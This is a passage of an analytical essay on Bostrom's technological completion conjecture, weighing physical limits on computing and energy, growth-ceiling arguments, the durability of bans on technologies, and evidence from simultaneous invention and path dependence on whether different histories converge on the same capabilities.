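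Physics also allows better performance than the best found in nature. Evolution is limited to small changes in organisms that must survive and reproduce at every stage, and it never produced a jet engine or a radio.

### Self-replicating probes

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined existence proofs with exploratory engineering in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They asked whether a civilization could send self-replicating probes to other galaxies, a more ambitious version of one of Bostrom's examples of mature technology.

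Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with taking Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, so the work would speed up. They calculate that the job would take about 31 years, assuming, among other things, that the collectors are one-third efficient and that turning raw material into working collectors takes five years. Launching probes towards every galaxy within reach would then use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. The probes could reach roughly 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, or about 4 billion at 99 percent of the speed of light.

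The energy calculation is the most convincing part. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, a civilization would need eight months of sunlight instead of six hours. The replicator is less certain, because Armstrong and Sandberg do not design one. They take its mass from earlier proposals and assume that people can eventually copy what nature does and automate what people do. The 31 years would begin only when the mining machines existed, so the figure covers construction but not the research before it.

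### Physical limits on computing

Physical law can also rule performance out. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit of memory may be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one, whichever it was in before. This lowers the memory's entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The minimum is

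E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, it comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

Nvidia rates its B200 AI processor, introduced in 2024, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations per second at 1,000 watts, or about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Comparing this with Landauer's bound requires an assumption about how many bits the processor erases per operation, which depends on the circuit. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the chip uses about 150,000 times as much. The factor is 1.5 million for 100 bits and 15,000 for 10,000 bits.

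Ordinary chips will probably not cover that distance. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that standard silicon chips could become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. Going much further would take a different kind of computer.

A different kind of computer might do better than the calculation above suggests, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid nearly all erasures by keeping its intermediate results and later running the steps backwards to clear them. The bound also falls with temperature, so a computer at 3 K would have a minimum a hundred times lower than at room temperature, although keeping it cold on a warm planet would take energy.

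Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, looked for limits on computation that no change of design could avoid. His *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000) starts from the quantum-mechanical result that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second. If it filled one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. Even if each operation on the Nvidia chip counts as 1,000 elementary ones, the chip is about 10³² times slower than Lloyd's limit.

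Such a computer is unlikely to be practical, because all its mass would have to take part in the computation as energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd does not explain how to contain it or program it. His figure is an upper limit on speed, and the feasible maximum may be far lower. Bostrom makes the same distinction when he estimates how much life the future could hold. He gives one figure for technologies that people can already describe and mentions far higher figures near the absolute bounds of physics.

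### The uneven distance to the limits

Progress still to come is spread very unevenly between fields. In some, engineers have nearly finished.

| Task | Present performance | Limit | Share of limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning electricity into motion in large motors | Over 95% efficient | 100% | Over 95% |
| Turning sunlight into electricity with one light-absorbing junction | About 29% (best laboratory cells) | About 34% | About 86% |
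| Arithmetic on a chip at 300 K | 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ J per operation | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J, assuming 1,000 erasures | About 1/150,000 |
| Getting energy from a kilogram of fuel | 4.6 × 10⁷ J (burning petrol) | 9 × 10¹⁶ J (converting all its mass) | About 1/2,000,000,000 |

No intellect, however great, will make a large motor twice as efficient, though it might make one lighter or cheaper.

Single-junction solar cells are near the limit for their design, which is 34 percent efficiency. They waste much of the light because they can't use photons with too little energy and lose the surplus energy from those with too much. Stacking several materials that absorb different colours avoids part of this waste, and such cells have already passed 47 percent under concentrated light. A forecaster who took 34 percent as the limit on solar power would have mistaken the limit of one design for the limit of all solar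 cells.

Fuel shows the opposite danger, that a physical limit may be far beyond what technology can ever reach. Fission releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram of uranium-235, far more than burning petrol does, but still less than a thousandth of the energy in the mass. Nobody knows a practical way to convert ordinary matter completely into energy. There may be a way that physicists haven't worked out yet, or even a mature civilization might never get near the limit.

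How far present technology is from maturity therefore depends on the field. A superintelligence that brought every field to its limit would barely change transport by electric motor but would radically change computing.

### The growth argument for a ceiling

Limits on particular devices don't prove that there is a limit on everything together. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offers a more general argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021). Suppose that the world economy grows by 2 percent a year for 8,200 years. Its output is then multiplied by

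1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even at the speed of light nobody could travel beyond it and back in that time, so each available atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky finds this hard to believe and concludes that growth at anything like the present rate must end within that period.

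Changing the numbers makes little difference. At 1 percent a year, the same multiplication takes about 16,000 years. It takes about 4,700 years if the economy doubles roughly every 20 years, which is the rate Bostrom gives for the world economy since the Industrial Revolution. Having ten billion times as many atoms would extend growth at 2 percent by less than 1,200 years.

The argument assumes a limit to how much economic value one atom can support. Karnofsky considers this very plausible but not a law of physics, and some critics reply that value can grow without more matter. If they are right, counting atoms does not establish a ceiling on output.

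Even if they are wrong, the argument shows only that growth at a steady percentage must stop. Output could still rise by a fixed amount each year, which would be a shrinking percentage of the total. Economic growth is also separate from technological progress. An economy might stop growing because it had used up the matter within reach, while its engineers still had much to learn. A mature civilization could keep growing by settling other worlds without inventing anything new.

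## Judging whether continued research would reach the end state

Even if there is a ceiling on what a civilization can do, research might never get near it. Bostrom thinks it would, based on the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, a civilization will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

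He presents this as a bolder version of the idea that broad research will eventually provide most of the important basic capabilities. The more cautious version might be enough for technological maturity, depending on which capabilities were missing.

### What the qualifiers mean

"Possible" here means consistent with physical law and with limits on materials, and "some" means that one workable route is enough. A civilization whose doctors halted ageing with drugs would have that basic capability even if nobody built a medical nanobot.

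The word "important" is looser. Bostrom gives no test for it, so a defender could dismiss any missing capability as unimportant. To test the conjecture fairly, people would have to agree in advance on a list of important capabilities. The short definition in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits both "important" and "basic" and covers all the capabilities that physics allows. Taken literally, this version is almost certainly false, for the same reason that no civilization could make every possible protein.

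"Effectively cease" would presumably apply to a world where only a few hobbyists still did research. It is less clear whether it applies to research that dwindles but never stops. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes how this could happen. Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that a falling population will start to shrink the economy in about 30 years.

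Suppose that the economy doubles every D years while it grows and halves every F years while it shrinks. The shrinking economy's output over all future time is proportional to F. An economy that kept growing would produce an amount proportional to D(2^(T/D) − 1) in T years. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + F/D)

If D is 23.9 years and F is 60 years, T is about 43 years. Adding the 30 years of growth before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, however long the decline lasts. If F is 120 years, the total is 92 years' worth. A capability that needed 200 years' worth would never be achieved, even if research never stopped. The conjecture holds in this case only if "effectively cease" covers research that dwindles without stopping.

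Hanson expects innovation to restart once fertility recovers, plausibly many centuries later, and he thinks cheap human-level AI could prevent the pause if it arrived in time. A temporary pause would lengthen H, the time human researchers would need to reach maturity on their own, but it wouldn't refute the conjecture.

### Why neglected technologies might arrive anyway

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that research could never provide it. Or it might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues in other fields.

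He expects neglect to end eventually. Researchers may reach the capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Powered flight is a good example. In 1714, Sandberg notes, Emanuel Swedenborg saw that a heavier-than-air machine would need a motor that was powerful enough for its weight. Few people worked on aircraft engines over the next 180 years, but engineers developed petrol engines for factories and cars. The Wright brothers' mechanic could then build a light enough engine in about six weeks.

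Genetic engineering has followed a similar course. In 1923, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane discussed using it to improve human health. Sandberg cites two people who have since tried to enhance humans without state oversight. Elizabeth Parrish underwent gene therapy herself, and He Jiankui edited human embryos. Neither could have worked out genetics from scratch, but both could use tools that thousands of scientists had developed for other purposes.

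Sandberg calls some technologies "sleeping beauties" because people knew about them long before anyone made the necessary investment. He mentions semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. Robert Hooke described one to the Royal Society in 1684, and France built the first national network more than a century later. Examples like these can only come from technologies that somebody eventually developed, but they do show that a technology can be neglected for a long time and still succeed.

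Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box that represents the space of obtainable capabilities. How people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Sand also slides from high places to low ones, as progress in one field spills over into others. The analogy helps illustrate the conjecture but does little to support it, because it assumes that the box has no sealed compartments, meaning capabilities that continued research would never reach, and that assumption is the point in dispute.

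### Hard goals and the steps towards them

Bostrom argues that people should eventually reach even a difficult goal if they can divide it into steps that are each feasible, however many steps there are.

Suppose a thief faces two combination locks, each with 30 dials of ten digits. On the first, each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, so the thief needs at most 300 tries. The second gives no sign of progress until all 30 digits are right, so the thief may need 10³⁰ tries. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 3 × 10¹³ years, over two thousand times the age of the universe. Both locks have a combination that opens them, but steady work is a practical way to find it only on the first.

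Most engineering so far has given feedback on partial progress. Rocket engineers could test an engine on a stand before they had a vehicle to put it in, and they could learn from a failed launch which part to fix. But we would expect to see this among the technologies people have managed to develop, because such feedback makes a technology easier to develop. From outside, a capability that gave no such feedback would look much like one that needed more time.

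Bostrom asks people who doubt that a technology will ever exist whether they doubt its feasibility or only its timing. Someone who doubts that ageing will be cured within 50 years may have no reason to doubt that it will be cured within 10,000. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't address the concern that some goals may have no intermediate steps.

### What could cause a permanent plateau

Bostrom also considers what might make technology level off permanently before it produced a posthuman condition, meaning one with at least one radical feature, such as a life expectancy above 500 years. He finds it implausible that progress has just stopped, at a time of exceptionally rapid change. He finds a plateau somewhat above the present level more plausible, but it would still need a cause.

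He argues that physical law is an unlikely cause, because known physics appears to allow a posthuman condition. Physical limits could not refute the completion conjecture anyway, since it covers only possible technologies. If physics allowed less than people think, the ceiling would be lower and a civilization might reach it sooner.

Complexity is a better candidate for a permanent barrier to progress. It would be one only if every route depended on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that engineers could not build by trial and error or from parts tested separately. The sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* argues that safety mechanisms often backfire because they add complexity and create new ways for things to go wrong. For example, hiring more guards increases the chance that attackers can recruit one of them. If each guard has an independent 1 percent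 chance of being recruitable, the chance that at least one is recruitable is about 10 percent with ten guards and 63 percent with a hundred. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that software development had run into its own complexity barrier.

Bostrom calls these arguments "problematic", but his main reply is that biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence could each lead to a posthuman condition, so barriers would have to block all three. This reply is stronger the more independent the routes are. If each route has a 30 percent chance of being blocked, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are blocked is under 3 percent. If the routes would all fail for the same reason, such as people's inability to manage very complex projects, it could be as high as 30 percent.

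The reply works much better against a plateau than in defence of the completion conjecture. Any one radical feature makes a condition posthuman, so a plateau requires barriers to nearly all such features. But the conjecture says that a civilization will obtain all the important basic capabilities, so it would be false if even one could not be reached by any route. Suppose there are 50 of these capabilities and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being permanently out of reach. On average the civilization would obtain 49.5 of them, but its chance of obtaining all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61 percent. Bostrom's conjecture could therefore easily be false of a civilization that still came close to technological maturity.

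There might also be a limit on how complex a society can become. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter attributed past collapses to falling returns from added bureaucracy and infrastructure, and a milder version of this could cause stagnation. Bostrom replies that advanced technology may not require a much more complex society than today's. Recent experience is some evidence against this, since the machines that print the finest patterns on computer chips contain more than 100,000 parts each, and no single company makes all of those parts.

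A barrier of this kind might stop human organizations but not a superintelligence, which could coordinate many copies of itself or understand a whole design at once. H would then be infinite while S, the superintelligence's time to maturity, remained finite. So the premise that sustained research approaches the ceiling may depend on who does the research.

### Deciding to stop

Humanity might also choose not to go further. Bostrom thinks this explanation must answer several awkward questions: how enough people would come to oppose research that now seems impossible to hold back, how they would enforce a ban everywhere, including on underground groups, and what would stop later generations from reversing it over tens of thousands of years. He says mind control or intensive global surveillance might keep a ban in place, but either could itself create a posthuman condition.

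That last objection does not support the completion conjecture, because a surveillance state could qualify as posthuman and still lack most of the technology that physics allows. Later in the same paper, Bostrom grants that a very stable political system with strong surveillance powers could preserve a plateau.

If such a state ended all research, the conjecture would still be true, because it applies only where research continues. But it would be false if a government banned work on one important capability, allowed all other research, and kept the ban in place forever.

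A ban is hard to sustain forever because any constant risk of breakdown, however small, eventually ends it. If a ban has a 1 percent chance of breaking down in each century, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000 years. If the risk is instead 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the ban has an 81 percent chance of never breaking down. A regime that kept getting better at enforcement could therefore refute the conjecture, even if its enforcement was weak at first.

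*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) leaves civilizations that give up dangerous technology out of its model because they could not expand quickly and would end up with an insignificant fraction of the universe. That is a sensible way to predict what an observer would see across billions of light years, but it gives no reason to think our own civilization won't be one of them.

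### Bans that failed and bans that held

Sandberg has collected cases of governments and industries trying to stop a technology, and many of these attempts failed. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban, and the US music and film industries backed bills against phonographs and video recorders. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code across borders. Decades of drug prohibition have not ended drug production, and chemists have invented new drugs to get around the law.

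Some restrictions slowed research more than they slowed use. Laws against recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific work on them, and research on psychedelics is only now recovering. In 1996 the US Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private and state funding kept much of the field going.

Sandberg also lists restrictions that have worked fairly well, including the widespread ban on human reproductive cloning. Several of them leave the underlying capability in place.

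| Restriction | In force since | What it has not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Convention against hostile environmental modification (ENMOD) | 1978 | Peaceful weather modification, which the treaty allows |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Some states and individuals have made or used such weapons |
| Protocol on blinding laser weapons | 1998 | Lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment |
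| National bans on human reproductive cloning | Mostly since the late 1990s | Cloning of other mammals, including monkeys |

The completion conjecture concerns whether anyone can do a thing at all. Our civilization has been able to make nuclear weapons since 1945, even though a treaty that keeps them out of most countries may save millions of lives. Human cloning is closer to an exception, since nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by essentially the method that produced Dolly the sheep, so general progress has probably made the forbidden step of cloning a person easier.

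Sandberg concludes that bans on a technology tend to work when it needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide on and enforce a ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight".

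These conditions can change over centuries. Sandberg observes that technological goals have generally become easier to achieve, and by more people, so a project that now needs a visible factory may one day need only a small workshop. Demand can change too, and a large population will always include a few people who want what nearly everyone else rejects. But monitoring technology also improves, and a future authority might detect small workshops more easily than governments now detect factories.

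The historical record is too short to tell which effect would be stronger. Every restriction in the table is less than 60 years old. People sometimes cite much longer ones, such as China's bans on overseas trade between 1371 and 1727 and the Ottoman ban on printing, but these ended, and Sandberg considers their content, duration and effect highly debatable. The record gives some reason to expect a ban to hold for decades under favourable conditions, but very little evidence about whether one could hold for 10,000 years.

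### Whether the conjecture makes technology unstoppable

Cremer and Kemp (2021) discuss the conjecture in *Democratising Risk*, where they criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to studying existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They object that this approach often seems to treat progress toward dangerous technologies as inevitable and almost autonomous. Its followers then ask how to survive each technology and pay less attention to who is building it, why, and whether anyone could stop them.

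Cremer and Kemp name the completion conjecture as one expression of this attitude. They also mention the views that military and economic competition will almost certainly force the development of strategically powerful technologies, and that controlling technology is too difficult to be worth attempting. They think all three views cause researchers to dismiss bans and moratoriums. The passage is almost unchanged in the later book version of *Democratising Risk*.

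Bostrom can answer part of this charge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines strong technological determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic and dictates social change. Bostrom's conjecture does not include the claim about social change. He writes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. The conjecture is also conditional on research continuing, so it does not imply that research must continue.

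His answer on whether technology follows an internal logic is weaker. Under the conjecture, social choices can affect when a capability arrives and which device provides it, but if research continues, no choice can keep an important capability away forever. This is a kind of determinism about the very long run. Sandberg, who takes the conjecture seriously, says he need not assume technology is autonomous. He thinks technology is hard to steer because so many separate people develop it, and some will always ignore the majority.

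Cremer and Kemp use weather modification as their case against determinism. The US military tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, and they write that the ENMOD treaty seems to have curtailed further research. But as Sandberg points out, the technology was limited and unreliable, so states may have given it up partly because it did not work well. Cremer and Kemp also mention that people used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. This is a good objection to the view that useful technologies spread automatically, but not to the completion conjecture, because the practical uses did eventually come.

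Cremer and Kemp's criticism is strongest on policy. The conjecture has no time limit, so it is consistent with a ban that works for a thousand years, and citing it as a reason not to try a 50-year moratorium is a mistake. Cremer and Kemp also observe that scholars of existential risk are often more willing to stop dangerous biological experiments than to stop AI research, and they suspect that the real reason is a desire for AI. Bostrom's framework makes that suspicion reasonable, since it counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. But the conjecture may still be true even if a theorist has this motive for believing it.

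### Hanson on running out of innovations

Hanson uses economics to predict a similar end state, without assuming a superintelligence. In a post on Overcoming Bias about whether art has limits, he predicts that growth from innovation, judged by its value to creatures like us, will essentially have ceased within a million years. He expects each new discovery by then to have very close substitutes, in value, among billions of earlier ones, even though there are far too many possible combinations for people to run out of things to discover. For example, a reader with a million superb novels to choose from gains very little from one more.

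He extends this to machines in his book *The Age of Em*. In a passage that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he writes that the search for useful devices and algorithms should reach "greatly diminishing returns", after which improvements would come astronomically more slowly. He supports this with a growth calculation like Karnofsky's, in which another million years at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰. That figure is low, since the doubling time of roughly fifteen years that Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes from Hanson would give about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

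To illustrate the objection that value can grow without more matter, Econlib (2009) imagined a universe that contains one person and a superb virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. Hanson replied in *Limits To Growth* that being emperor of an infinite universe would be fun, "but not that fun". If an experience were 10²⁹⁵⁰ times as good as ordinary life, a person should give up a large, certain improvement for an absurdly small chance of it, and he thinks nobody would.

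This is a good reason to think that the value people can get from technology is limited, but it is weaker evidence about how much they will be able to do. Engineers might find fewer and fewer useful improvements because they were close to what physics allows, or because the remaining large improvements were all like the lock without clicks. Innovation would slow down in both cases, but the civilization would be technologically mature only in the first.

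Hanson's time limit of a million years is also very loose for estimating H, because the argument is equally compatible with 5,000 years, which is 200 times shorter. A cosmologist can still reasonably treat research as finishing almost at once, since a million years is about 0.007 percent of the age of the universe.

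## Checking whether different histories lead to the same inventions

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box, and he assumes the box's shape is fixed. People decide where to pour, but their choices don't change which inventions are possible or what each one requires. An empirical criticism is that inventors build on what already exists, so a civilization with a different past might have developed different technology. If so, two civilizations could each do research for 100,000 years and still have different capabilities, and there would be no single end state for a superintelligence to reach early.

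Nobody can rerun history to find out. The best substitute is to look at people and civilizations that worked without knowing about each other.

### Inventing the same thing at the same time

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such coincidences in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961.

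These lists show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because the compilers went looking for coincidences. Brian Potter, a writer on the history of technology, avoided this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and checking whether each had more than one inventor. He concluded that multiple invention was extremely common. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the patent scholar Mark Lemley says that almost all significant technologies had more than one inventor, and that the exceptions often came from an accident or an experimental mistake.

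The writer Kevin Kelly, in *What Technology Wants* (2010), concludes that an invention is inevitable once its prerequisites exist. One of his best examples comes from the Second World War, when secrecy separated the teams working on nuclear energy. Six teams, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, independently derived the four-factor formula, which helps physicists calculate whether a chain reaction will keep going. The teams used different notation and emphasized different factors, and only two used the formula in their experimental work.

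But all these teams had been reading the same journals until shortly before the war. German chemists published their discovery of fission in January 1939, and physicists everywhere started from it. Bell and Gray also shared a scientific background. Coincidences like these are good evidence that people with the same knowledge tend to take the same next step, but they provide little evidence about what people with different knowledge would do.

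Merton argued that when only one person makes a discovery, others would usually have made it independently if the first success had not stopped them, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains. He was probably right about many cases, since researchers often drop a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it. But if we assume this about every discovery with one discoverer, no historical record could count against the theory.

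Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several lists into 1,546 cases and counted how many had two discoverers, three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly infers that it is essentially random who discovers what. The distribution has another implication, which is less favourable to his argument. If each possible discovery has μ discoverers on average, the share with exactly k discoverers is

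P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

When μ, the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, is 1, 26 percent of possible discoveries have several discoverers, 37 percent have one, and 37 percent have none. A historian could therefore compile a long list of multiple discoveries without noticing that researchers had missed more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

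The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that avoid this problem by sampling the discoveries in a field. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians. About 63 percent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 percent said it had happened on their current project. Clancy assumes respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, so he estimates the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 percent.

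A scientist who does 40 projects, each with a 2.5 percent risk that someone else gets the result first, has a 64 percent chance of this happening at least once. So duplication can be common in scientists' careers even though very few ideas have a second discoverer.

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has unusually complete data. Researchers normally submit a finished structure to the Protein Data Bank before they publish it, and the submission usually stays confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to see when separate teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins. They found independent discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

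Hill and Stein also estimated how many citations each protein was likely to attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. Many more teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

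This explains how Potter can find that multiple invention is common even though the average patent has no rival. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy calculates involved only about 0.02 percent of successful applications. Most patents are for minor improvements that few other people would have bothered to look for.

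Clancy then asks what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody has made it after 20 years. At 10 percent a year, which he considers possible for important ideas, that chance falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but that the positions of "the branches and twigs" are not. Discoveries are most fragile when nobody can see their importance in advance.

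The completion conjecture, that continued research will eventually provide every important basic capability, allows far more than 20 years. If a discovery has a 2 percent chance of being made each year, the chance that it is still missing after 200 years is under 2 percent. Even if the annual chance is only 0.1 percent, the chance that it is still missing after 5,000 years is under 1 percent. These figures hold only if the annual chance stays constant. It could rise as instruments improve, or fall towards zero as researchers move into fields where the question never comes up.

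There is some evidence that research diverges when researchers are separated. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent. The economists translated paper titles into English and compared each title with its five closest matches on each side. Before 1914, an American paper on electricity was about as similar to its closest German matches as to its closest American ones. Similarity to the German papers then fell, relative to the American ones, in every year of the war. It stopped falling once journals circulated again, but it didn't fully recover.

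Titles show what people worked on but not what they could eventually have found out. The war also gave the two sides different problems to solve, and four years is a short time. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer, and Clancy cites a Harvard mathematician who needed a Soviet colleague's help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But it is far from clear that the quality of mathematics changed much when the separation ended. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or each side may have found them independently.

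### Civilizations that developed apart

The Americas provide a longer test because they had almost no contact with other continents between about 10,000 BC and the age of sailing ships. Kelly cites the archaeologist John Rowe, who listed 60 cultural innovations common to the ancient Mediterranean and the high Andes, including slingshots, reed boats and counting boards. People in South America and Southeast Asia both invented the blowgun and used darts with a fibrous piston and a poison that didn't spoil the meat.

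Another archaeologist, John Troeng, catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and a region made up of east Asia and Australia. Of these, 22 also appeared in the Americas. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which each region acquired them. The correlation was 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

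These correlations are impressive, but they measure only the order of inventions that several regions shared. The catalogue leaves out inventions that only one region made, so those could not lower the correlations. Some of the order is also unavoidable, since people need thread before they can make textiles. And the first Americans may have brought some of the 22 innovations across the land bridge from Asia.

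Other inventions did not appear twice. When the Spanish arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had no iron tools, oceangoing ships or wheeled vehicles. Mesoamerican craftsmen had put wheels on small figurines, but without horses or oxen a cart would have been much less useful. As far as historians know, only the Chinese invented gunpowder, and everyone else learned of it from them. The Americas might have developed all these things by the year 3000, but contact with Europe ended their isolation.

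### Early leads and lock-in

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Brian Arthur applied the idea to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a passage quoted on the blog Snarkmarket, he writes that "insignificant events" may give one technology an early lead, which brings more users and further improvement until that technology locks out its competitors.

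Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two engines. Half of them, in random order, value engine A ten points above engine B, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each sale adds one point to that engine's value for all later buyers, because mechanics learn to repair it and engineers learn to improve it. At first, each buyer chooses the engine she prefers. But once one engine is 11 sales ahead, its added value outweighs any buyer's preference for the other, so every later buyer chooses it. Chance will eventually produce such a lead, after 121 sales on average, and each engine is equally likely to get it. The losing engine might have become much better if it had received the same development.

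Duncan Watts and two colleagues observed a similar effect in an experiment with music. More than 14,000 people listened to 48 unfamiliar songs. Some could see how often others had downloaded each song, and the researchers split these listeners into eight separate groups. One song that ranked 26th among listeners without this information came first in one group and 40th in another. *Predicting hits may be like predicting the weather* (Slee, 2007) reproduces Watts's explanation that small early differences in popularity grow. But the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, so quality limited the effect of luck. Songs are also mostly a matter of taste, whereas people won't buy an engine that doesn't run.

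The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists had learned QWERTY because it was on the machines, and employers had bought those machines because typists knew QWERTY. August Dvorak patented a supposedly faster layout in 1936, but it never caught on. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

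Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that Dvorak had probably been involved in the Navy's tests, and that a government study in 1956 had found no advantage in switching. If they are right, the arrangement of the letters may be due to luck, but it hardly slows typists down. If David is right, people can still type, but somewhat more slowly than they could with a better layout.

Some scholars worry that path dependence has become too flexible a concept. *Path Dependence or Path Creation?* (2010) reports the complaint that people use the same mechanism to explain both why old institutions persist and why new ones appear. If the mechanism can explain either outcome, an example of either is weak evidence for it.

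### Late inventions and the influence of users

An invention that arrives long after it became feasible is better evidence of contingency. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford suggests first checking whether the invention was technically possible and had a market. Many apparent delays turn out not to be delays once this is checked. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a broader search by Potter, who used the AI model Claude to look for inventions that could have come earlier. Most inventions could not have, and useful technologies usually appeared quite soon after they became possible.

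The randomized clinical trial is one of the exceptions. Doctors divide patients by chance, treat one group and compare the results, which requires no advanced equipment. The physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed something very similar in the seventeenth century, but medical researchers didn't adopt the method until the 1940s. This 300-year delay counts heavily against the claim that inventions arrive on schedule, but not against the completion conjecture, which makes no claim about when they arrive. Like Sandberg's sleeping beauties, such examples include only inventions that eventually arrived.

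The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in the 1980s that users also shape technology, because different groups see the same device differently. In their best-known case, the bicycle, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it was dangerous. Inventors introduced air-filled tyres to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at the tyres until riders using them started winning. Pinch and Bijker concluded that engineering alone did not determine the modern bicycle, since people first had to agree on what they wanted from a bicycle. This is convincing about the design, but the high-wheeled and modern bicycles both let people travel faster than walking under their own power.

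### Whether the course of technology is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the evidence for convergence. They argue that people's choices now will do little to change which technologies humanity develops, in what order, or how, because prerequisites fix the order and economic incentives ensure that somebody takes each step. They have a commercial interest in the question, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

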